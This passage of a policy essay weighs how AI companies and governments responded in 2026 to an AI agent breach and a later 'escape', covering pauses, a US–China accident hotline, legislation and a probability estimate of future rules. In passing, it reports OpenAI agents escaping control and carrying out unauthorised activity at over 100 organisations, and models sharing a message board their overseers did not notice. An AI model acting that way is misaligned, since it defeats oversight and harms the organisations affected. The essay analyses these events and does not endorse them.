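Companies and governments did more after the breach than before it, and Amodei names the breach as one of his two reasons. But the breach did not cause everything on the list. The employees' letter may already have been in preparation, and Anthropic says its delay was unrelated to any incident. Amodei had also asked for government action by 10 June, a month before the attack, when Axios published *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

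The enforceable rules fit the claim worst. Legislators in Brussels, California and New York had passed their laws before July, without waiting for AI to cause a disaster. After the breach, companies and governments responded with promises, pauses and a hotline. At the end of November, Amodei was still outlining what a federal law might contain. Binding rules therefore do not seem to have required visible harm, and harm on this small scale does not seem to have been enough to produce new ones quickly.

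OpenAI reacted faster the second time. It announced its first pause five weeks after the breach, but began the second on the day of the September escape. It also reviewed its agents' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. Optimists expect this kind of learning, but the changes OpenAI made in August didn't prevent the second escape.

The breach also showed a weakness in relying on warnings, since a company can't learn from one it hasn't seen. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that the company noticed only after the attack.

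The US–China channel is the closest parallel to the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline about eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, while the AI channel took less than three months after a much smaller scare. Like the hotline, it requires little of either side. At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, so the two governments agreed to warn each other about accidents while continuing to compete in ways that could cause them.

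### What five months can show

The breach happened less than five months before the start of December, which is very little time for a government to make law. If incidents like this one led to binding rules after an average of two years, with the same chance in every month, there would still be an 81% chance of seeing no new rule in the first five months. If such incidents never led to rules, the chance would be 100%. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely in July should now put the probability that such incidents never lead to rules at about 55%.

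Governments can act faster than they have on AI when they want to. Five months after Chernobyl, states adopted a treaty that required them to warn each other about nuclear accidents. But Chernobyl was far worse than any AI accident so far, and the treaty did not require states to reduce the number of reactors.

Fewer of these responses are independent than it seems. Most involve the same two companies, which watch each other closely, and almost all followed a single incident. Anthropic's stock market debut, Trump's opinions and his series of meetings with Xi also influenced several of them. Companies and governments might have responded differently under another president or in a worse year for investors.

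None of the pauses so far has tested how a company behaves when holding back could mean losing the lead permanently. Anthropic's delay will be a better test in January, because Amodei has said he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety. Extending it while OpenAI released a stronger model would be much better evidence of restraint than the first six weeks. If Anthropic resumes on time, outsiders will need to know what the evaluators found to tell whether it met its safety standard or gave in to pressure to catch up.
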